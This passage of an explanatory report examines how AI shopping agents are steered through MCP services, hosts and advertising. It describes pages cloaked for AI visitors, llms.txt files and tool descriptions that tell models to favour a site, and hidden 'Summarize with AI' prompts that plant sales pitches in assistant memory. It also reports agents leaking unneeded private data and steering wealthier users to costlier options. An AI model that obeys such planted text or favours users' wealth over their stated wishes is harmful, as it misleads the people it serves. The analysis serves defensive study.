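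When the market gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They had to ask about prices and amenities to do so, so conversation between agents can recover facts that a short listing leaves out.

The same agents were poor at waiting for competing offers. Across the models, agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accepting the first of several equal offers does the user no harm, but an agent that pays before the others arrive can't compare them. A business could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

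When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra results led agents to contact worse matches and accept their early offers. If so, a service could hide a good hotel by listing it among many others, as well as by leaving it out.

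Early offers also influence agents that don't accept them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in simulated trading, the first offer anchored the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market. An early quote of €145 might therefore change what an agent considers a reasonable price for a room.

Training can reduce this weakness. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes an example from the seller's side. An untrained sales agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After training on negotiations, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing one. A host can achieve part of the same effect without training by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them to the model together, in random order.

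### The same fact in different words

A service can also change how it presents a fact. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect in money. They showed models two closely matched products, such as headphones or coffee machines, and balanced the order in which the products appeared. They added a sentence to one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time.

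In one test, both products had the same return rate, but one listing gave the share of buyers who kept the product and the other the share who returned it. With GPT-4o, the positive version was worth 22.3% of the price for headphones. If the effect carried over to hotels, such wording would let Casa Graça at €128 compete evenly with a matching hotel at about €105. The effect varied greatly between models:

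| Model | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | Best-seller claim with 10,000 customers | "Only a few left in stock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 0% |

The best-seller claim adds information, so a model may be right to give it some weight. The two statements about returns contain the same information, so preferring one to the other is plainly an error. The percentages also depend on how sensitive a model is to price, since even a weak sales claim will offset a large price rise if the model is barely sensitive to price.

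Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of first place in the same way. It was worth at most 3.2% of the price on models that were highly sensitive to price, 14% on GPT-4o mini and more than 80% on two models that were largely insensitive to it. They also had a language model write 12 truthful versions of one full product description without changing the facts. With GPT-4o, these could offset a price premium of 2.3% to 8.0%, depending on the version.

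A host could reduce framing effects by converting such statements to one standard form, for example a return rate of 10%, but this wouldn't recover omitted facts. Allouah, Kireyev and Buecheler gave the models complete listings, so their experiments don't show whether an agent treats a missing fee as a warning sign, as Milgrom's buyer would.

### Pages that only agents see

A website can show an AI agent different content from what it shows people, a practice called cloaking. The agent's user is unlikely to notice, because they usually receive only the agent's answer, whereas people who shop for themselves can compare what they see with what a friend sees.

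*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured this on 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. The researchers requested each page as an ordinary Chrome browser and again under the names of various AI agents, keeping the rest of the request the same. Repeated visits as Chrome showed how much each page changed on its own, so they didn't mistake a new headline for cloaking.

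Requests under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses, received the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the altered pages had innocent explanations, such as a simpler layout for automated visitors. An invented bot with no link to an AI company received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so the AI names accounted for at most 1.7 points of the difference. The rate of altered pages was higher on shopping sites, at 7.5%.

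Only four sites added text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Two served documentation for programming agents, and a third had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored copy. Ordinary browsers didn't receive it, and neither did a visitor using the name of Google's search crawler. Chen and colleagues link this case to an incident reported in August 2026, when a blogger found that *TIME* was serving AI bots a different site with advertisements built in.

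Open instructions to agents were more common. Of 6,648 websites, 17% had a public file called `llms.txt`, meant to help language models use a site. About 70 sites used the file to tell models how to describe the site, to prefer its pages over other sources, or to recommend its products. Across six models, the share of answers consistent with such an instruction was about seven percentage points higher when the instruction was left in than when it was removed. A warning that the text was untrusted barely changed the increase.

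Changes to a page can have large effects on an agent's answers. Removing text from test pages changed the answers in important ways on a larger share of pages than normal variation between two browser visits did, by 61 to 78 percentage points. For replaced text, the difference was 31 to 60 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed differences in images and prices, and that a site might cloak only requests from an AI company's own network addresses, so the low number of sponsored pages is a minimum.

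Chen and colleagues recommend that an AI search service also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. An agent that uses MCP could similarly compare Tejo Stays' tool result with its public website and might find the missing cancellation fee. If Tejo Stays sold rooms only through agents, there would be no public page to compare, and the agent would have to check with the hotel or another service.

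## What the host application removes and adds

Even if Tejo Stays sends every fact it has about Casa Graça, the host decides how much of it the model receives. A host can keep a service out of its directory, load only some of its tools, shorten its results or drop its promotions. It can also add its own text, including advertising. The service can't see these changes, because MCP keeps the conversation with the host.

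### Too many tools and too much text

Hosts have a practical reason to remove things, since agents perform worse when they have too much to read. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that work well separately can make an agent less effective when it has them all at once. It surveyed 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries in 2025, launching each server, using a program to list its tools, and using GPT-4.1 to plan test calls.

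Their example adds GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents. The team can then use a web browser, the command line or the new server for any job on GitHub. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version. The agents may then spend several steps looking for a fault they created themselves.

Most servers in the survey offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256, and ten others offered more than 100. At the time, OpenAI allowed developers to give a model at most 128 tools and advised them to stay below 20. A user who connected GitHub's server, with 91 tools, and the browser-control server Playwright, with 29, would have 120 tools, six times the advised number. Microsoft cites another study in which large sets of tools lowered the performance of some models by up to 85%. That figure is a worst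 case from models of 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected newer models to perform better with many tools.

Hosts can respond by loading only some of the tools. The editor VS Code sorts tools into groups, and GitHub's server lets an agent switch on a set of tools as needed. This saves space, but the model can't choose a tool in an unopened group. If a host filed Tejo Stays under "travel" and Alfama Rooms under "local services", a hotel search might open only the travel group, and Alfama Rooms would lose the booking without being compared with Tejo Stays.

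Long results cause a similar problem. Half of the 1,312 tools that ran successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned 557,766. The table shows how many of these tools would overflow a model's context if an agent called them repeatedly:

| Context size | Example of a model | Tools that overflow it in one call | Tools that overflow it within ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tokens | GPT-4.1 | 0 | 19 |
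| 400,000 | GPT-5 | 1 | 48 |
| 128,000 | GPT-4o | 16 | 104 |
| 32,000 | Qwen 3 | 56 | 269 |
| 16,000 | Phi-4 | 93 | 378 |

Results that fit can still harm performance. Microsoft cites a study in which overlong responses reduced it by up to 91%. Long results also cost more money, because the model receives the history again on every pass. A result of 4,431 tokens, the mean in the survey, would add 88,620 tokens of input over 20 passes.

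Microsoft recommends that hosts summarise long results or split them into pages. With pages, the agent can read ten hotel listings and request the next ten if none is suitable. With a summary, the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless the host keeps the original. MCP leaves this choice to the host, so a service can't rely on its results being handled in a particular way.

Hosts also have trouble identifying which results are worth keeping. Servers can flag a result as an error, but many don't. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 unflagged results (59%) as describing an error. One academic search tool returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." Some errors may have occurred only because many servers required a login that the researchers didn't have. Still, a host that deleted only flagged errors would have left most of the error messages in the context.

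A host or directory can also rewrite a service's text. According to Microsoft, Anthropic used an agent to test faulty tools and rewrite their descriptions, which cut the time agents took to complete tasks by 40%. Microsoft's researchers suggest that directories could supply a different version of each tool's definition for each model. Tejo Stays would then need a way to check what the directory had written on its behalf.

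### OpenAI's rules for plugins

A host can set conditions that a service must meet before it reaches any user. OpenAI runs a shared directory for ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, and calls the entries plugins. A plugin can contain an MCP server, written skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set out what a developer must do to get a plugin into the directory and keep it there.

**Steering the model.** OpenAI forbids model-readable text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins. A tool can't be named `pick_me` or `best`, and its description can't favour the plugin over others or encourage broader use than the user's request warrants. The instruction in Exa's description to use its tool for any task involving code would break this rule. The phrase "highest quality" would break a separate rule against unverifiable claims if it appeared in the plugin's listing.

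Such a ban benefits services as well as users. Tejo Stays and Alfama Rooms would both earn more if neither paid for promotional wording, but neither can afford to stop alone. A directory that stops both at once solves that problem, provided it treats them equally.

**Advertisements.** Plugins must not serve advertisements or exist mainly to advertise, so Tejo Stays couldn't add an offer from a car rental partner to its hotel results. Plugins also can't sell subscriptions or promote upgrades, although they can explain that a feature requires a different plan. Paid ranking is harder to police, because a reviewer who ran a test search would see an ordinary list of hotels even if Casa Graça had paid Tejo Stays for first place.

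**Irrelevant results.** A tool may return only data directly relevant to the user's request and the tool's purpose. OpenAI tells developers to leave out session numbers, timestamps and logging data unless the request strictly requires them. This keeps filler out of the context, but it can remove useful evidence. For example, a cautious developer might delete the time Tejo Stays last checked a price, which would help an agent judge whether the price is still valid.

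The rule limits what a service can add but doesn't require it to report everything that matters. Tejo Stays could comply and still omit Casa Graça's cancellation fee. The best argument against the omission comes from another rule, which bars a plugin from offering a worse version of a feature than the service's own website does. If the website's search shows the fee and the plugin's search doesn't, a strict reviewer could object.

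**Conversation history.** A plugin can't request the full conversation, collect earlier turns or try to reconstruct the chat, so Tejo Stays can't ask for a transcript in which the user discusses Alfama Rooms' prices. A tool may have a short field for the user's intent if that clearly improves the result. OpenAI also tells developers not to request raw location fields, such as a city, and to get the location through the host instead. OpenAI presumably means the user's own location, but a literal reading would also cover the `city` field that Tejo Stays needs for its search.

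Several other rules fill gaps in MCP. OpenAI counts an irreversible transaction as destructive, so a tool that makes non-refundable bookings must carry that annotation. A service can't charge ChatGPT users extra, even though MCP lets it see which application sent the request. OpenAI also keeps plugins out of the directory if they are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service, which would exclude impostors like the server that copied Postmark users' emails to attackers.

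To enforce the rules, OpenAI verifies developers' identities and requires a working demonstration account for any service with a login. Plugins go through an automated review, and developers can appeal if it flags their annotations. Skills go through an automatic scan, and embedded web pages may need extra review. OpenAI can also remove a plugin after approving it. The guidelines include no figures for rejections or removals, and no description of how OpenAI would detect a service that changed its results after approval. Sample data in a demonstration account wouldn't show which hotels Tejo Stays leaves out for real customers.

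OpenAI also decides which approved plugins to promote. Those with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for better placement in the directory or for proactive suggestions. OpenAI can therefore have ChatGPT suggest Tejo Stays, even though Tejo Stays can't tell the model to prefer it. Satisfaction is a sensible criterion, and the guidelines don't offer placement for sale. However, they don't specify how OpenAI measures satisfaction or weighs it against other factors, so a service that lost its placement would have trouble finding out why.

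The ban on advertisements spares users from seeing a promotion from every service, and it also reserves advertising in ChatGPT for OpenAI.

### Advertising in assistants

By late 2026, ads were an established part of ChatGPT, the largest assistant. OpenAI had announced its plan for them in January. According to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About the Ecommerce Advertising Landscape Q1 2026* (2026), ads would appear after the answer, but not for users under 18 or on sensitive topics.

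If the host keeps an ad out of the model's context and shows it only after the answer is finished, the ad can't have influenced that answer, but it can still affect the next one. When the traveller sees a hotel ad and asks whether the hotel is any good, the host has to give the model at least the hotel's name and may add the advertiser's description.

In other assistants, advertising is closer to the conversation. Amazon Ads sells sponsored prompts in Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and "Conversational Ads" in its home assistant, Alexa+. Amazon also runs the store that sells many of the advertised products, so it can earn from both the ad and the sale.

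Some advertisers want to influence the answer itself. Scope3's *AI-Native Advertising Surfaces* describes brands buying influence "within the same reasoning context as an LLM's response", which gives them access to the context while the LLM is forming its advice. The description is also a sales pitch, since Scope3 sells advertising technology and helped found the Ad Context Protocol.

### Sponsored intelligence

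The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launched on October 15, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation* (2025). It is mostly for buying and managing advertising through agents, but one part, called sponsored intelligence, lets an assistant hand its user over to a brand's own agent for a conversation. AdCP's *Release notes* label this part experimental, so its format can still change with six weeks' notice.

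The developer documentation from AdCP (2026) sets out four calls. The host makes all of them, and the brand's agent answers:

| Call | What the host sends | What the brand's agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| `si_get_offering` | The offer's identifier and, optionally, what the user wants | Whether the offer is available and, optionally, its details and matching products |
| `si_initiate_session` | What the user wants and identity information | A session number, its status and, optionally, an opening reply |
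| `si_send_message` | The session number, with a message or the user's response to a button | The session's status and, optionally, a reply, an interface or a proposal to hand the user back |
| `si_terminate_session` | The reason for ending the conversation | Confirmation and, if the user is buying, a checkout link |

Suppose Casa Graça's owner runs such an agent. When the traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the host can check whether the owner has a current offer and then open a session. The owner's agent can reply with text, buttons, and product cards that show a title and a price. The host can attach an advertising purchase number to the session, which lets the owner link the conversation to that purchase.

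SkillsMP's *build-si-agent*, a copy of AdCP's guide for developers, gives the brand's agent control of the brand's voice, product knowledge and the record of the conversation. The host controls the relationship with the user, consent to share the user's identity, and the checkout. It can also end the session itself. The guide lists ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Arc as assistants that could hand a user over, but doesn't show that any of them has adopted the system.

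The host has a lot of freedom in how it uses the brand's reply. It could show the words unchanged in a marked part of the screen, or give them to its own model to use in an answer. Growl's *AdCP Explained* points out that the standard covers how agents buy advertising but not how an ad appears inside a chat answer. Companies can build that part themselves. Affinity's *Contextual Weaving Format*, for example, uses AdCP's framework to have a publisher's model work information about a brand into its responses, and states that the format isn't part of the core standard.

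These two designs need very different labelling. If the user is talking to Casa Graça's agent in a separate session, the host can keep "Sponsored" on the screen until the session ends. If the model has read the owner's text and then recommends Casa Graça for its character, no single sentence is the advertisement, so the host would have to label the whole answer or explain that payment affected the recommendation.

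According to Scope3, AdCP's rules for sponsored intelligence include disclosure requirements. *Sponsored intelligence (SI)*, from another advertising company, Thrad, describes the principle behind them, which is that payment may affect which suitable options the assistant presents, but never what it states as fact. This would stop the owner of Casa Graça from paying for a false claim that it is quiet, but not from paying for a place on a short list that omits a cheaper, equally suitable hotel.

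AdCP's data formats are less specific about how the user should learn of the payment. According to AdCP's documentation, a brand's agent only has to return the session's number and status when a session starts, and a product card only needs a title and a price. Neither requires an advertising label, so a host that wants one has to add it.

AdCP does have detailed disclosure fields for advertisements in general. They let an advertiser specify a disclosure's exact text, its position, the places where it applies, the regulation behind it and how long it must stay visible, including whether it must remain throughout or only at the start. These instructions make sense for a video or a banner, but they are harder to apply to an assistant's answer because the model may have rewritten the advertisement before anyone sees it.

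AdCP's supporters and critics also disagree about transparency. A spokesperson for the consortium told Digiday that AdCP makes advertising more transparent because buyers deal directly with sellers. Augustine Fou, who researches advertising fraud, argues in PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards* that more automation means less transparency, since agents can act for people with bad incentives. One seller's system logs everything the two sides' agents exchange. These logs can help a brand check what it bought, but the traveller has no access to them and sees only the finished answer.

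Users also have no formal vote on the rules. The organisation that governs AdCP gives equal weight to four classes of members: brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers.

### A label, a warning and a citation

Even if a service discloses everything properly, the disclosure has to survive the host's processing. Suppose that a host permits sponsored results and Tejo Stays returns this text:

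```text
Sponsored: Casa Graça, €128 a night.
Warning: the third-floor fire escape is closed until 20 May.
Source: Lisbon fire service notice, 3 May 2027.
Hotel Rossio Sul, €141 a night.
```

The host has a subagent condense several searches, and the subagent's summary reads "Casa Graça is cheapest at €128, with some repairs until 20 May; Hotel Rossio Sul costs €141." The main model then recommends Casa Graça as the cheapest option. No step adds anything false, but the user isn't told that Casa Graça paid for its placement, that a fire escape is closed, or that the fire service reported the closure.

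A summary can lose information from each item in a different way. It can leave out the word "Sponsored", which explains why the hotel is on the list, because the user asked about price and dates. It can shorten the warning to "some repairs", which is still true but no longer mentions the danger. If it merges several sentences, a reader can't tell which part the fire service citation supports.

A label can be lost even before the result is summarized. Judging by the survey of open-source clients described earlier, if a result contained both text and structured data, 15 of the 19 clients would forward a label that appeared only in the text to the model, and nine would forward one that appeared only in the structured data. These counts don't measure how often the label then appears in the model's answer.

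Small losses at later steps can add up. If each of three rewrites keeps a label 90% of the time, and the losses are independent, the label reaches the user in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of cases. Suppose also that hotels have paid for 30% of the agent's recommendations. About 10% of the recommendations without a label would then be advertisements. (These rates are invented.) A user who has learned to look for labels would take all of them for independent advice, so unreliable labels may mislead people more than a plain notice that any result could be sponsored.

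Dropping a label before the main model sees it can also change what the agent recommends. Most of the models in Wang's exploratory tests were less likely to pick a promoted tool when it was labelled "Sponsored". If models treat hotels the same way, a summary that omits the label removes information the main model would have used, and printing the label under the finished answer doesn't undo the effect.

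Researchers could measure how many labels survive by planting known labels in tool results and counting how many appear on the user's screen. Advertisers already have a reason to track part of this, because they want proof that people saw the ads they paid for. Under *MCP Ad Format Specification v1.0*, an unofficial format for ads in MCP, the advertiser pays only when the assistant's software sends a signed confirmation that it displayed the ad. A tracking image in the text counts for half as much, since it works only in applications that preserve web addresses. The format also requires a "Sponsored" label in the user's language. If the signed confirmation had to cover this label too, a host that dropped the label would lose the payment.

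*Agent-Native Ad Disclosure Minimums (v0.1)*, an unofficial proposal, would require any agent response with promotional content to carry an explicit classification, such as `agent_ad`, along with its original source. The advertisement would have to remain recognisable as one after an agent had summarised it. The proposal cannot force hosts to comply, but its approach is sound because software can preserve a separate field more reliably than a model can preserve a word in a paragraph.

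A host could apply this to every step with a simple rule. Give each piece of text a payment label *P* of 1 if someone paid for it and 0 if nobody did. When a step combines several inputs, the output takes the highest label among them:

*P*(output) = max(*P*(input₁), …, *P*(inputₙ))

The label then stays attached through any number of summaries, whatever the model writes. But if one of 40 hotels is sponsored, the rule marks the entire comparison as sponsored, and users will soon ignore a mark that appears on everything. Keeping a separate label for each hotel avoids most of this problem, but the host then has to match each sentence in the answer to the right hotel.

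Warnings and citations need similar treatment. The host could store the fire service's notice with Casa Graça's entry and display its exact words whenever the agent recommends the hotel. It would have to choose which warnings to show, since a page of routine ones about wet floors would make the one about the fire escape easy to miss.

In slides on advertising technology, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes that consent and opt-out systems assume a human receives the notice and makes the choice, and that agents break this assumption. The firm is writing about privacy notices, but the same problem arises when a service sends an advertising label to an agent and no person reads it.

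### What a host can reasonably remove

Removing some content clearly helps the user. A hostile instruction that never reaches the model can't mislead it, and few people want their agent to read half a million tokens to answer a simple question. Deleting duplicates, error logs and hotel results outside the requested dates also leaves more room for relevant facts.

Saving tokens is a much weaker reason for dropping labels and warnings than for shortening results. A one-line warning might take 20 tokens, less than 0.5% of the mean result in Microsoft's survey. A host that shortens a 4,431-token result to 400 tokens can keep the warning and still save over 90%. Sources and payment labels are similarly short.

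Relevance is a better argument, but it depends on the host's judgement. Suppose Alfama Rooms offers a room for €155 a night, with 10% off for stays of two nights. A two-night stay would cost €139.50 a night, which is within the traveller's €150 limit. If a filter deletes the discount as a promotion, the agent sees only the €155 price and rejects the room. The traveller pays more or gets a worse hotel because of a rule meant to protect them from advertising.

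A host that sells advertising could also profit from this kind of mistake, because hotels have more reason to buy ads if unpaid offers disappear while paid ones remain. Alfama Rooms and the traveller could not tell whether the filter was biased or merely inaccurate, since the hotel would see only that it had lost a customer and the traveller would see a reasonable recommendation.

Hosts can reduce the damage by marking what they remove. A note such as "38 more hotels omitted" lets the model request the rest and keeps it from attributing the short list to Tejo Stays. The host can also keep the full result outside the context so the agent can look up details later. MCP already lets a service return a link to a long document instead of its text, although only four tools in Microsoft's survey did so.

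The user could also have access to the original results, at least for purchases and other decisions with lasting effects. Most people would never open them, but a consumer group or a researcher could compare a sample with the agent's answers and check whether paid hotel listings lost fewer details than unpaid ones. Services would like a similar record of what the host did to their text. The host would have to keep that record brief, because a full account of what it removed and why could reveal which competitors the user was considering.

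## What services learn about the user, and who holds the user's memory

What Tejo Stays offers an agent depends partly on what it knows about the traveller. Every tool call sends information to a service, which can use it to find a more suitable room or to charge more for the same room.

### What a request gives away

A service gets most of this information from the arguments of a tool call. In the Lisbon search, these include the traveller's maximum price. Tejo Stays also receives the client's name and anything the traveller types into its forms. If the traveller has signed in, Tejo Stays can match the search to their account, including past bookings and the prices they accepted.

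A series of calls can reveal more than any one of them. An agent that searches for the same dates on three evenings, then raises its price limit, shows that the traveller is keen to go. OpenAI's ban on collecting the conversation probably doesn't prevent Tejo Stays from learning this, because it only needs a log of the searches it receives.

Some retailers hope to receive much more. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes plans for shopping in which a user's agent would send the seller the user's credentials, payment methods, loyalty memberships and budget constraints. The seller's agent would respond with an offer for that customer.

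### The cost of revealing a budget

In the Lisbon search, the agent set the optional `maxPrice` field to €150. Suppose Tejo Stays sets its own prices, a room costs it €60 a night to provide, and four travellers each want a room and will pay at most €90, €110, €130 and €150.

If Tejo Stays can't tell the travellers apart, it has to charge them all the same price. It makes the most by charging €110, which sells three rooms and makes 3 × €50 = €150 a night. It would make €120 by charging €90, €140 by charging €130 and €90 by charging €150. If each agent reveals its user's limit, Tejo Stays can charge each traveller €1 less than that limit and make €236.

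| Traveller's limit | Price if the limits are secret | Price if the agents reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| €90 | No booking | €89 |
| €110 | €110 | €109 |
| €130 | €110 | €129 |
| €150 | €110 | €149 |

The traveller with the €150 limit pays €78 more over two nights and has no reason to complain, since the room is within budget, while the traveller with the €90 limit gets a room that would otherwise have been too expensive. Revealing a budget can help people who have little to spend, but if an agent always fills in the budget field, its users don't get to choose whether to reveal it.

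Competition limits the damage. If Alfama Rooms has an equivalent room for €115 and the agent asks both services, Tejo Stays loses the booking by charging €149. An agent that accepts the first offer within budget loses this protection. The host could also leave `maxPrice` out of the call and filter the results itself, but it would then have to process more rooms.

### Agents that disclose too much

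Agents often send private details that a service doesn't need. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday requests and found that between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. In one case, a weather service received a street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", when the city name would have been enough. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the share to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model.

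Those models date from 2024, but later ones have the same problem. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on simulated business tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the tasks built around private data. However, they included about 51% of the private facts they should have left out of support tickets, and about 35% of those they should have left out of messages handing work to another team.

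Tickets and messages are mostly free text, where an agent can write anything. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, 36.9% of which had at least one loosely defined text field, such as `notes` or `context`. If Tejo Stays offered a `notes` field, an agent might write that the traveller wants a quiet room because they are recovering from surgery. The reason is true and relevant, but asking for a quiet room would have been enough without mentioning the surgery.

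Fu and Fu built a filter that checks each value before an agent sends it to a service. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether that service should have it, then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. They tested the filter on four models with 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. On the ordinary tasks, agents without the filter sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about, compared with 9% for agents with it.

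Telling the models to protect privacy cut the leaks even further, but they then completed only 55% to 87% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, compared with at least 93% without the instruction. With the filter, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without it if the user approved every request, and about 93% if the user refused them all. Fu and Fu simulated the user's answers, so the test doesn't show how often real people would approve requests without reading them.

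The filter also worked with tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, reducing the number of tasks in which the agent leaked something from 24 of 26 to one. On the ordinary tasks in the main test, it let through 2% of the most sensitive data it should have stopped, such as medical and financial records, but 55% of the details that look harmless, such as preferences and schedules. Those details can be enough to estimate what someone will pay.

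### Offers tailored to the buyer

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent. Some buyers' agents received a description of their customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but no budget. Others received only a budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Alavi and Nozari had set the actual limit at one of six levels from $50 to $500.

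When the agent had a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the customer's true limit, with an average error of $48. When the agent had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar, with an average error of $92. Removing every personal detail from the first group's conversations barely helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar because the agent's questions and reactions to prices also indicated the customer's limit.

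A traveller might therefore reveal less by giving the agent a secret limit than by describing their job and tastes. But an agent with access to a mailbox or stored memories often has both kinds of information. Alavi and Nozari suggest shopping through an anonymous intermediary or rotating the customer's profile, though they accept that either would make the service less personal. Their experiment measured how well a seller could guess, and no seller in it raised a price.

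A user's own agent can have a similar effect even when every price is fixed. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models identical requests from invented users with different finances. The models chose from the same 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes. Eight of the 13 systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

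A wealthier traveller may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone doesn't show harm. But some agents took wealth into account even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Blocking the agents' access to financial data nearly removed the gap for flights. Blocking employment data widened the insurance gap by 12% to 40% in three models, which relied more heavily on the remaining financial information. A host that wants to keep wealth from influencing the agent's choices has to withhold financial records from the agent while it shops.

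The same concern arose over the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through AI agents that Google announced in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. In a letter to Google, US Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the company's plan to let businesses offer "personalized recommendations and upsells". Lindsay Owens of the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, warned that this meant analysing people's chats to overcharge them. Google denied this and, according to PPC Land, pointed to existing restrictions in its merchant policies.

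Owens was responding to an announcement, so the warning was a prediction about how sellers would use the system. It also combined upselling with charging more for the same room. An upsell offers the traveller a better room for more money, and the traveller can refuse. Charging €149 for the €110 room is harder to detect, because the traveller never sees the lower price. *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* (Swant, 2026) reported that such tools could soon challenge efforts to regulate pricing based on personal data.

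### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Stored memory is text that a host saves from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gained this feature in February 2024, Gemini in February 2025 and Claude in September 2025. *PersistBench* (2026) cites extracted system instructions which suggest that these assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, whatever its subject. If the traveller mentioned a pay rise in January, the model may still have that information when it searches for a hotel in April.

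The agent can then disclose stored information in the wrong setting. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes a 2025 test, CIMemories, in which leading models inappropriately disclosed up to 69% of stored personal attributes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's outputs can also reveal whether a particular memory, such as one about a pregnancy, was in its context, even when they don't repeat it.

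Companies also have a reason to add memories to a user's assistant. Microsoft found hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, some of which tried to store an entire sales pitch in the assistant's memory. The model might treat that pitch as the user's own preference. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers marketed them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". It also warned that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers post there.

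Most assistants have a settings page where users can read and delete stored memories, and Microsoft 365 Copilot also lets them turn memory off. Microsoft advises users to look for entries they don't remember creating and to consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. But users can't easily verify a deletion. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues point out that deleted content may survive in a search index, a cache or a backup.

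### The argument of "Protocols and Power"

Hosts also benefit from being the only ones with a user's history. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that as AI models become more alike, companies compete through what they know about each user. A useful assistant attracts more conversations, and the data from them makes it more useful. A user who leaves has to start again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

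MCP makes it easier to switch hosts, since a new host can connect to the same services as the old one. But Moure and colleagues note that both services and hosts can limit this by deciding what to expose. Reddit, Twitter and Meta had all restricted access or started charging for it. OpenAI, at the time, gave other developers no way to retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. Tejo Stays could similarly share its prices with every agent but keep the traveller's booking history for its own website.

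Moure and colleagues want regulators to require the largest platforms and AI companies to give accredited developers free access to users' data, with users' consent. They cite European law, which already requires banks to share account data with licensed companies. For memory, they propose a standard kind of MCP server that any assistant could read from and write to. Users could keep all their memory in one hub of their choice, or each host could expose its own store.

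If companies refuse, competition authorities could treat requiring customers to use a host's own memory store as illegal tying, or making customers take one product to get another. The proposal would also require companies to keep intimate conversations separate from advertising, let users erase their stored data, and save nothing by default when a user raises a sensitive subject.

Open protocols don't guarantee competition, as Moure and colleagues acknowledge. Email and the web both run on them, yet Google dominates email and browsers. Companies also have different incentives, since a challenger gains customers by importing memories but a leading host gains little by exporting them. Claude can now import memories from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues describe such transfers as best-effort, with no shared format or guarantee of completeness. They may be enough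 for a page of preferences but are poorly suited to moving years of history.

### The Human Context Protocol and its successors

*Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol, which would put a user's preferences under that user's control. Assistants would request the parts they needed, and the user could withdraw permission later. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server with three tools, for defining the kinds of preferences it holds, searching those preferences and updating them.

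Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division, describes a fuller design in which one component checks permissions, another selects the minimum information for each request, and a log records which agent read what. For the Lisbon search, the agent might receive "quiet room, no stairs" but nothing about the pay rise. Earlier personal data stores struggled because people had to host them and keep adding data. The report argues that language models make this easier because users can state their preferences in ordinary language.

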